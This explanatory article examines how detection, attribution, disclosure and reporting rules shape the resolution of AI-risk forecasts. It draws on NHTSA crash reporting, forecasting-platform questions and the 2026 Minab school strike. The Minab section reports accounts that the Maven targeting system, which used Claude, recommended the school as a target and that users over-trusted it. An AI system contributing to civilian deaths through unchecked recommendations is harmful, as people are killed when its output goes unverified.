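# How Incident Attribution and Disclosure Limit the Resolution of AI Risk Forecasts

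## From an AI failure to a resolved forecast

AI risk forecasting means estimating the probability of future failures and harms that involve AI systems, such as a driverless car killing someone in a given city this year. Much of it takes place on public platforms, where many people forecast the same question and the platform later scores them against the outcome. The platform relies on documents to determine that outcome. Before the question's deadline, someone has to notice the failure, work out that an AI system caused it, categorize it and publish enough detail for an outsider to check. Forecasters therefore have to predict how people and institutions will record a harm, as well as whether it will happen.

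### An invented crash

In an invented case, a driverless taxi turning right in an American city on 2 June hits a pedestrian on the crossing and breaks her hip. The car transmits its sensor data (telemetry) to the company that runs it, and the company's staff know of the collision within minutes. Five days later, the company files a report with the federal road safety regulator and claims the written account of the crash as confidential business information. The regulator's next monthly data file, published in late June, lists the crash but redacts the account. Federal accident investigators have started work but have not published anything.

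A forecasting platform has meanwhile been running this question: "Will an automated driving system cause an injury to a pedestrian in the United States by 30 June, according to a US federal agency?" When the deadline passes, a crash has put a pedestrian in hospital, but no agency has named its cause, so the platform's administrator rules NO. Eighteen months later, investigators conclude that the car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian.

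Although nobody in this case lied or broke a rule, the forecast question was resolved incorrectly because different people controlled different steps between the threshold being crossed and the decision on how to resolve it.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | A qualifying AI failure or harm happens in the world, whether or not anyone records it | Nobody who keeps the record |
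| Detection | Someone able to report the event learns that it happened | The company, through its telemetry |
| Attribution | Whoever the question relies on finds that an AI system caused or contributed to the event | The federal investigators |
| Classification | Someone places the event in a reporting category, such as a severity level or a type of automation | The company, when it fills in the form |
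| Disclosure | The relevant facts become public, in full or in part | The company, which claims confidentiality, and the regulator, which rules on the claim and publishes the rest |
| Resolution | The platform rules that the question came out YES or NO, or annuls it | The platform's administrator |

The regulator here is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, which can demand crash reports from carmakers and seek recalls of unsafe vehicles. The investigators belong to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency whose five board members vote on the "probable cause" of an accident, according to the NTSB's *Post Accident Guidance* (2024).

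Investigations as slow as the one in the story are ordinary. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, the board issues a preliminary report about a month after an accident, with facts from the scene but no finding of cause, and the final report can take one to two years. If a forecast question is open for six months and requires a finding of probable cause, a crash during those six months has almost no chance of resolving it YES.

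NHTSA's crash reports arrive much faster, but they don't establish whether the automation contributed to the crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, whether or not it contributed. A row in the public file is therefore evidence only that the system was on. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold three items that an outsider would want when judging the cause: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions its designers meant it for, and the narrative of the crash.

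### Two kinds of driving automation

The word "automated" in the invented question also needs a precise definition. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the main division in American crash reporting is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must supervise throughout. An automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5 and performs the whole driving task, usually only within set conditions such as certain roads or weather. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no such human within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system is not restricted to set conditions.

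Under NHTSA's definition, an ADS remains an ADS with a safety operator on board, and a prototype counts as an ADS if its makers intend the mature version to be one. Two cars can therefore belong in different files even if they behave alike and the people in their driver's seats are doing the same thing.

Whether a car has an ADS or a Level 2 system affects how much anyone learns about a crash. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that ADS vehicles tend to have advanced recording and telemetry, so their companies can generally report a crash promptly and in detail. Private owners drive most Level 2 cars, many of which record and transmit far less, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA therefore warns against treating its reports as a representative sample, since a company with better telemetry can report more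 crashes simply because it knows of more. Attribution is also harder at Level 2, because there is always a human driver who was supposed to prevent the collision and is an obvious candidate for the blame.

### What a forecasting question settles

A forecasting question is a precisely worded question about the future, with rules for deciding the answer. On Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, each question has an open date, when people can start entering probabilities, a close date, after which they can no longer change them, and a resolution date, by which the platform expects to know the outcome. The rules usually name a resolution source, which is the report, dataset or news coverage that decides the answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend authoritative sources that will still exist when the question is resolved, with a fallback in case they do not.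 Under the same guidelines, the platform rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The person who resolves a question about a crash therefore relies on records made by others and is not expected to investigate the crash.

Some forecasting questions, as Metaculus explains, are about what a particular organisation will publish. Others are about the truth, and use the resolution source as an acceptable approximation of it. A question's wording often doesn't show which kind the writer intended. The invented question could be read either way. A forecaster who thought it was about cars might reasonably have given a high probability, while one who thought it was about federal agencies' schedules would have given a low one.

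Metaculus asks question writers to apply the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who sees the future could say definitively whether its criteria came true. The test is a good guard against vague words, but it helps less here because a clairvoyant could answer "Did the car cause the injury?" and "Had an agency named the car as the cause by 30 June?" with equal confidence, and would give opposite answers.

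Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, is more explicit about the gap. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, unless a question specifies otherwise, staff decide outcomes using the credible open-source evidence and media reporting available when the question's open period ends. They date an event by when it happened and will move a closing date back to match. They also acknowledge that forecasters must consider how likely open-source reporting is, so a single forecast has to account for both whether the event happens and whether it is publicly reported.

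The forecast is then scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower is better, and a 70% forecast on a question that resolves NO scores 0.49. A forecaster who gave the invented crash 70% gets that score even though the car did injure the pedestrian. Good Judgment Open adds up the squared differences for both answers, which doubles the figure.

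### Why silence becomes NO

Most questions about AI harm have the form "Will X happen by this date?" They resolve YES only if someone documents the event, and NO if the date passes without that documentation. An undocumented event therefore gets the same ruling as one that never happened.

Most yes-or-no questions on forecasting platforms resolve NO. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. The agents resolved 29.1% YES and 70.6% NO, close to the roughly 30% YES the researchers report for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. These shares do not measure how many events go unrecorded, because many of the NOs were true non-events. For example, the researchers noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan,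 questions about whether it would follow through within three months almost always resolved NO.

They also observed that a lack of reports is decent evidence that a sufficiently prominent event didn't happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would know. This inference is unreliable for obscure technical or bureaucratic matters. One of their questions was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain executive orders. The AI agents resolved it wrongly because they treated a lack of search results as a lack of new names. The record existed but the agents missed it, so an event can be lost even at the last step, when the question is resolved.

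An expert forecaster rechecked 100 of the rulings and found four errors, only one of them a NO that should have been YES. This is reassuring about the agents' rulings, but the check could not detect events that left no public trace, because the expert searched the same public record as the agents. The questions also leaned towards regulators, courts, markets and diplomacy, where institutions publish their own acts. Companies less routinely announce that their products have hurt someone.

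Question writers can tilt the result further towards NO. Metaculus notes that a high burden of proof "tips the scales" towards NO, as does a YES that would take a lot of research to establish. It allows such questions as long as they have a clear way to resolve as either YES or NO. The invented question formally meets that condition, because a federal finding of cause would have resolved it YES, but no agency could have made such a finding in time.

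A platform can also decline to rule on a question's outcome, which forecasters call annulment. Metaculus uses two labels for such questions and scores neither kind. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, because reports conflict or the available material lacks the answer, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions have failed. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. Of the 100 questions that their expert rechecked, three warranted annulment, all because data were missing. A government shutdown had halted one source, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish what the question needed.

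When nothing is disclosed, a question can therefore resolve NO or be annulled, depending on how its criteria are worded and how the administrator reads them. The invented question required a finding by an agency, and no agency had made one, so NO was the correct resolution.

### Missing, late and wrong records

Some events never enter the record. Suppose the car on 2 June had been a private one with Level 2 assistance and little telemetry, and its driver never told anyone that the assistance was on. The police would have recorded an ordinary collision, the manufacturer would have had nothing to report, and the forecasting question would never have resolved to YES. Driving is still one of the areas where AI incidents are better documented. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel that an AI incident must pass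 through to reach a public database, with filters much like the steps above. It rates a fatal autonomous-vehicle collision under a regulator's investigation among the incidents most likely to get through. Its example at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. Forecasters who treat a lack of reports as a lack of harm will be most wrong about cases like that one.

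A late record differs from a missing one because the event does become public, but too late to count in the forecast's resolution. The delay can arise during the investigation, as in the invented case, or much earlier. NHTSA's five-day deadline for serious crashes runs from the day the company receives notice, and a manufacturer that depends on customers' complaints may receive notice long after the crash. Platforms seldom change a resolution afterward. Metaculus can re-resolve a question if the original resolution was wrong given the information available at the time, but a finding published eighteen months later does not show that it was. Good Judgment Open by default ignores revisions to data after their first release. A longer window between the event deadline and the resolution date would have allowed the invented question to resolve correctly, but it would not help with the unreported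 Level 2 crash.

Some events enter the record on time but under the wrong cause. If police had first stated that the pedestrian stepped out against the light, newspapers would have repeated it, and the administrator would have ruled NO based on what looked like positive evidence. This kind of error can also produce a false YES, which a missing or late record cannot do on a question of this form. NHTSA requires companies to report a qualifying crash even if the report rests on an unverified allegation, so a driver's mistaken claim that the assistance was on can lead to false attribution, in which the record shows an AI-caused event where none took place.

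Classification errors do similar damage, even when no one misjudges the cause. NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of its order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS or vice versa, and it has been working with them on corrections. When a Level 2 crash is reported as ADS, it is left out of the count for a question about driver assistance and added to the count for one about driverless cars.

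## How forecasting questions define an AI-caused harm

A record can settle a forecasting question only after the question's writer has defined what it means for an AI system to cause a harm. Four questions about large AI disasters define this in quite different ways. A missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 is a useful test case for them because people still dispute AI's role in it.

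### Four causal tests

The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars. Its criteria require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. A disaster doesn't count if a human ordered the system to cause it or if it resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly. The community forecast was 80% in both January and November 2025. In January, the middle half of forecasters were between 67% and 85%.

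The word "malfunction" was a late addition. An earlier draft, which *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* presented to readers of the forum LessWrong, had the same two thresholds but covered an event "precipitated by AI". The draft's writer was looking for disasters that would suggest alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is a serious problem. One reader brought up MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and wondered how much "AI" it involved. Under the final wording, it is also debatable whether MCAS malfunctioned, because it responded as designed to a faulty sensor.

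The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) depended on opinion, namely whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The final forecast was about 1%, and Metaculus resolved the question NO on 15 January 2025. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had a looser test, since the attack only had to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "in some important way", but it also resolved NO. Because the final forecasts on both questions were 1% or less, the two rulings are little evidence of how an administrator would treat a contested case.

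Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and the market price serves as the forecast. The criteria for its question *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* require more than blame. An official report must state that the use or misuse of a deployed AI system was a primary cause of the deaths, or a major news organisation must credibly report such a finding. The system must also have been directly involved, either by controlling something such as a vehicle or weapon or by making a specific operational decision that people followed. The market stood at 73% on 1 February 2026.

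A clarification in December 2025 considerably widened that question. A trader asked whether it would count if a fleet of self-driving cars was safer than human drivers but still killed people occasionally, eventually reaching 1,000 deaths. The creator replied that it would, as long as the deaths met the test for blame. The original criteria call for one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents", and it's hard to see how unrelated collisions over several years form a chain. Someone who had read only the original text would have been forecasting a much rarer event.

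The fourth question, from the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, is how many thousand deaths, or billion dollars of damage, an AI system will cause within three days. It is one of about 30 questions that Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer in *You should forecast the future of AI*. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* reproduces the text. "Cause" means primary cause, which Carlini explains as legal or moral fault. If an AI system designs a bridge that no human reviews, and the bridge collapses, the deaths count. If an engineer who knows the system is fallible reviews and approves the design, the engineer is at fault. On 16 December 2025 the market gave 64% to the lowest range, up to 100 deaths or $100 million by 2027.

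| Question | Causal test | Human error | Who or what decides | If nothing qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "AI malfunction" | An AI system behaves unexpectedly and sets off the event | Negligence disqualifies the event | Metaculus's administrators | NO once 2032 begins |
| dschwarz and will_aldred, "widely attributed" | Wide attribution to an AI cyberattack | The title has no rule on it | Metaculus's administrators | NO, as in January 2025 |
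| Manifold, "blamed" | Use or misuse of AI is a primary cause | Humans may share the blame but not carry all of it | Official reports or major news; the creator or moderators in borderline cases | NO on 1 January 2036 |
| Manifold, Carlini's question | AI is the primary cause, in the sense of fault | A human who reviews and signs off takes the blame | The text names no source | A total of zero |

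The forecasts estimate different risks, and small changes in wording may account for large differences between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives 2026 forecasts for an "AI-driven" event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put this at 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) at 70%, and the general public at 35%. Both experts and superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the figures gives very roughly 15% to 18% by 2031, compared with 80% before 2032 on Metaculus. The institute's threshold for deaths is lower than Metaculus's, so it can't explain the lower forecast. Its damage threshold is a hundred times higher, which could explain much of the gap, but the causal tests and the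 forecasters differ too. The two Manifold prices are weaker evidence than either, since traders had bet very little play money on them.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead in March. The three counts differ, but all are above 100 and far below 1,000.

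The American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, and how the system can suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them. Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest, whereas The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

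People disagree about whether Maven contributed to this particular mistake, but nobody seriously disputes that it was central to the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years, although a wall seems to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates,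 and Maven's output included it as a recommended target for the first day.

Some people at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven too much, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Some users expected it to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time for extra checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the launch.

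Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, had blamed human analysts six months earlier. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades, and that the analysts missed both the changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. In both accounts, people supplied bad data, but the accounts differ on whether trust in Maven then made matters worse. On that point, Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation, but both sets of sources were anonymous and no published finding supports either account.

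Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software failed, and that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. After the strike, it added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. In March, Albergotti reported that Anthropic and other AI companies had publicly struggled with the concern that the military would eventually ask language models to make targeting decisions, and added that the technology was far from capable of making them.

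O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so AI's causal role in the strike is not established. Even a full account might not settle it, because the answer depends on what would have happened without Maven. The false record was older than the war, and human planners working from it might have chosen the same building, though they would have worked more slowly and had more time to check. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

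### Applying the tests

On the public evidence so far, the strike would not resolve any of the four questions as YES, but the reasons differ, and some of the rulings could easily change.

The strike killed enough people to meet the threshold in the Metaculus question about a malfunction, but O'Connor cites former officials who say the AI-supported systems in the war largely did what they were programmed to do. If Palantir never built Maven to catch stale records, its users were relying on a check that didn't exist, and the criteria exclude that kind of human negligence. If Maven was supposed to catch them and failed, an administrator could reasonably call it a malfunction, but would still have to decide whether the unread note and the missing review amount to negligence that disqualifies the event. The UN mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify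 the target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence", which points towards human fault. The question covers events up to the end of 2031, so the Pentagon still has years to publish something that changes the ruling.

The "widely attributed" question excludes the strike, which was not a cyberattack, did not take place in a G20 country and came after the deadline. But a question writer could easily apply the same test to military targeting, and an administrator could then defend resolving the question as YES, NO or Ambiguous. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) clearly attributes the strike to AI. The article's summary more cautiously lists reliance on Palantir's system, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts, as something that "contributed". Albergotti's headline has the opposite message. The administrator would find many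 people attributing the strike to AI, many others denying it, and no rule for how many make an attribution wide.

Manifold's question about blame requires at least 1,000 deaths, so the strike's death toll alone rules it out. If the threshold were 100, this question would be the closest of the four to a YES. The criteria allow a credible news report of an official finding, so Bloomberg's article might serve as the source even if the Pentagon never publishes. They also cover the misuse of an AI system, which describes overreliance much better than "malfunction" does, and they exclude only deaths that the source attributes "solely" to human error. But they require a primary cause, and Bloomberg's officials described overreliance as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Other officials had told The New York Times in March that bombing the school was ultimately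 "human error" whatever the investigation found, as Futurism noted. The question's creator would have to judge on the balance of evidence, with NO as the default.

The 157 deaths would fall in the second-lowest range of Carlini's question, from 100 to 500, if AI was at fault, but human approval of the strike probably keeps them out of the total. EconoTimes points out that Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final call, though he gave this personal assessment before any findings were public. Carlini gives one example in which no human looks at the bridge and another in which an engineer reviews it properly. People approving targets from a list that took minutes to compile may have done something in between, which neither example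 covers. Carlini also defines an AI system as one that acts without human input, which hardly fits software whose users feed in the candidates.

In Carlini's (2025) survey of his readers, many of those who expected little damage reasoned that nobody would connect AI systems directly to critical infrastructure within six years. They seem to have had in mind disasters caused by AI in direct control. Their argument doesn't cover a system that only makes recommendations to people under pressure to act quickly.

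One example of a qualifying incident in Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is a strike by AI-led military hardware that its operators did not intend and that would not have happened under manual direction. That wording would probably exclude the Minab strike, even if an inquiry found that Maven's recommendation had been decisive, because the operators intended to hit the building but were mistaken about what it was.

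The rules on human error affect these rulings more than anything else in the criteria. They are reasonable, since without them any disaster in which somebody had used AI software might count. But many AI systems in dangerous settings have a human nominally in charge, like the driver of a Level 2 car, and that person will nearly always have done something wrong. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* goes further and excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risks and ignored them. Under that rule, a company could keep a disaster out of the count by documenting a fault beforehand and deploying the system anyway.

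### Strict wording

Stricter criteria leave less room for judgment, but they can also make a question harder to resolve YES. ProjectVictory, the creator of Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, excluded incidents caused by operator error. For options about misaligned agents, ProjectVictory also wanted unambiguous proof that an AI system had acted maliciously and intentionally. In the comments, a user called WilliamGunn objected that nothing would ever resolve YES on those terms, because the evidence is never that direct. WilliamGunn suggested either admitting the element of judgment, with a wording such as "Will I believe that...", or relying on a public database of AI incidents. ProjectVictory replied that the strict criteria were meant to avoid rulings based on speculation or rumours. ProjectVictory would accept official confirmation that AI was directly involved, and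 did not require proof that the incident could not have happened without it.

The Minab strike supports ProjectVictory's worry about rumours. AI became a prime suspect within days of the strike, according to Albergotti, before anyone had published evidence of what went wrong. A question that depended on wide attribution to AI might have resolved YES in that first week, and the platform would have recorded an AI-caused disaster based on a guess. Strict criteria guard against such false attribution and make two judges who read the same documents far more likely to reach the same ruling.

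However, the judges agree because someone else has to make the difficult decision. Suppose a platform had asked whether the Pentagon would publish, by 31 October 2026, a finding that an AI system was a primary cause of a strike that killed at least 100 civilians. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported, and Central Command declined to discuss the role of AI while the investigation was under way. The general leading the review submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command then held on to it, Egypt Independent reported. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, an Associated Press investigation found that there was still no final accounting (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

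By September, officials who spoke to Bloomberg were saying that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Every judge would have resolved the invented question NO, whether the unpublished report blamed Maven or cleared it. The ruling would have been undisputed but would have contained almost no information about AI, so WilliamGunn's objection holds for questions of this kind.

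The problem is worse because the Pentagon would be publishing a finding about its own conduct, whereas the NTSB investigates accidents in which it played no part. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, yet in March President Trump told reporters that Iran had done it. A forecaster trying to predict how the strict question would resolve would have learned more from the electoral calendar than from studying how Maven works.

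Manifold's criteria for blame reduce this dependence by accepting news reports of a finding as well as the finding itself. The judge then has to decide which anonymous officials to believe. In March the judge would have relied on Albergotti's sources, who blamed human analysts, and by September on Bloomberg's, who added overreliance on Maven to the list of failures. The same question could therefore have resolved differently depending on the month it closed.

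## The federal reporting order for automated-driving crashes

Automated-car crashes in the United States are recorded more regularly than air strikes because the companies behind the cars must report them by law. NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times since. The order currently names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency's request to renew its crash reporting.

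The resulting files are a convenient source for resolving forecasts because they are official and free, and NHTSA updates them every month. But the number of crashes in them also depends on what each company knows, which version of the rules applied at the time and how much the company has redacted.

### From the collision to the public file

Suppose a driverless taxi and a private car with Level 2 assistance each have a collision on 2 June. To be reportable, each collision must first count as a crash, which NHTSA defines as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated car can be involved in a crash without hitting anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and this contributes, or allegedly contributes, to a collision between two cars behind it.

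The automation must also have been on at some point within 30 seconds of the crash, though a failed attempt to switch it on counts too. A car at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, which gives a human driver enough time to take over and make a mistake. NHTSA keeps the window this wide to allow for handovers between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car are in control.

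A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, which can be information of any kind from any source, including telemetry, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article. A company that first hears in November about a crash in June can therefore still report it on time, and one that never hears about it does not break the rules by leaving it out.

Whether the crash is reportable then depends on how bad it was and on the type of automation:

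| Outcome of the crash | ADS vehicle | Level 2 vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An air bag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the outcomes above | Report within five days | No report |
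| Property damage above $1,000 only | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car was alone or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |

The reporting criteria for injuries, air bags and tow-aways cover any vehicle in the crash. If the taxi broke a pedestrian's hip on 2 June and its operator knew at once, NHTSA should have a report by 7 June. If the taxi did only $1,500 of damage to a parked van, the deadline is 15 July, 43 days after the crash, so a forecasting question that closes on 30 June could easily miss the report. If the Level 2 car did the same damage, no report is due.

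Companies must update a five-day report by the 15th of the month after they learn something materially new about certain items, such as the severity of the injuries or whether the automation was on. NHTSA notes that they don't have to seek out this information. If a passenger dies in hospital three weeks after the crash, the report will show the death only if the company learns of it. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on ADS crashes.

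NHTSA publishes one file for ADS crashes, another for Level 2 crashes and a third for crashes in which the company did not report the type of automation. The files include the month and year of each crash but not the day, to protect privacy. A question about crashes "before 15 June" therefore can't be resolved from the files alone. Anyone writing a question about a particular type of automation also has to specify how to treat the crashes in the third file, which NHTSA leaves out of its own charts.

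### Telemetry and missing mileage

Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, shows how much a company's crash count can depend on its telemetry. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA about two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB had investigated. Ford learned of the one in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

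Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate how the system performed, but it had not designed those programmes to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports argued that a company technically able to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to find and report their crashes. In reply to criticism of the definition, NHTSA pointed out that notice can come from any source, not just telemetry, but this doesn't help if no one tells the company. These crashes were fatal and drew federal investigators. Manufacturers are much less likely to hear about less serious crashes from such sources.

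Tesla is at the other end of the range, with about 85% of all Level 2 reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an ongoing investigation by the electric-car news site Electrek. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Tesla's two Level 2 systems. Electrek believes that Tesla's customers also drive more miles with assistance on than any other company's, so the share doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous. The high share is probably due partly to those extra miles and partly to better crash detection, but the files provide no way to separate the two.

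Forecasters can't calculate crash rates from these reports alone because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. If one company reports 300 crashes in 300 million miles of automated driving and another reports 30 in 10 million, the first has ten times as many reports but only a third of the crash rate. A forecaster who saw only the totals would wrongly rank the first company as the more crash-prone. If the second company also learns of only half its crashes, its true rate is six times that of the first.

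NHTSA says it leaves out mileage because the order is an early-warning system for finding defects and was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency can demand mileage when it follows up a suspicious crash. Leaving it out is reasonable for an agency that needs to decide which crashes to investigate, but it makes the files a poor source for forecasts about how safe a system is. Electrek (2026) notes that Tesla does not publish auditable mileage, so outsiders cannot check whether its crash rate is rising or falling.

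The Level 2 count is also likely to grow as the systems spread. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main trade association of carmakers in the United States, reports that the systems were in about a quarter of new vehicles from the 2021 model year and a third of those from 2023, and that by 2025 one common form was available in roughly half. Whether Level 2 crashes increase therefore depends partly on how many equipped cars are sold.

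### The rules changed in June 2025

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. It replaced NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which had applied since 15 May 2023. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) compares the two versions and explains most of the differences.

| Rule | Until 15 June 2025 | From 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, a trip to hospital or a vulnerable road user | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days |
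| Vulnerable road users | The crash must involve one | A vehicle must strike one |
| Level 2 crashes in which towing is the only qualifying outcome | Report within five days | No report |
| Minor ADS crashes | Report all of them monthly | Leave out damage of $1,000 or less if another vehicle struck the ADS car |
| Several companies responsible for the same vehicle | Each may have to report | One report is enough, unless another company has materially different information |
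| Months without a crash | File a report confirming there was nothing to report | No report |
| Updates | Any materially new information | Materially new information about listed items |

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while its own follow-up often came several days later. Companies usually contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash anyway. Some had also complained that reports written within a day were more likely to be wrong. Duplicate reports had little value for investigators and sometimes caused confusion when it wasn't clear that they described a crash the agency already knew about. The $1,000 threshold excluded many reports of another driver bumping into a stationary automated car. NHTSA had found these "fender bender" reports less useful than others for deciding what to investigate.

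These are sensible reasons for an agency with limited staff, but the changes broke the continuity of the data. Suppose a forecasting platform had asked, "Will NHTSA's files show more ADS crashes for 2025 than for 2024?" To isolate the effect of the rules, imagine that ADS vehicles have 100 crashes every month. In 20 of them, another driver hits a stationary ADS car and does less than $1,000 of damage, which is reported only under the old rules. In another 20, two companies each file a report under the old rules but only one does under the new ones. Ignoring updates, the old rules produce 120 reports a month and the new rules produce 80.

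| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that happen | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Separate crashes in the files | 1,200 | 1,070 | 960 |
| Reports in the files | 1,440 | 1,180 | 960 |

In 2025 the old rules apply for five and a half months and the new ones for six and a half. The question resolves NO. The total falls by 11% if the administrator counts crashes and by 18% if the administrator counts reports, although the real number of crashes has not changed. Even if the real number had risen by 10%, the files would contain about 1,177 separate crashes, fewer than in 2024.

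An administrator could also get a much lower figure, 520 crashes for the whole year, by overlooking NHTSA's archive. The archive holds reports filed under earlier versions of the order, and the main download contains only those filed since 16 June 2025.

The change would have affected the question less if it had covered only outcomes that both versions treat the same way, such as ADS crashes in which an air bag deployed or someone died. The writer could also have asked for the number of distinct crashes, using the identifier with which NHTSA links reports of the same incident. NHTSA warns, though, that this identifier can be missing or wrong when a company omits details such as the vehicle identification number.

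### Objections and renewal

The order needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal demands for information. Nobody has to respond to such a demand unless it has a valid OMB control number. On 6 March 2023, OMB last approved the collection of crash reports, for three years. In March 2026, NHTSA invited comments on renewing it for another three years and received fourteen comments. Most commenters supported renewal but wanted changes.

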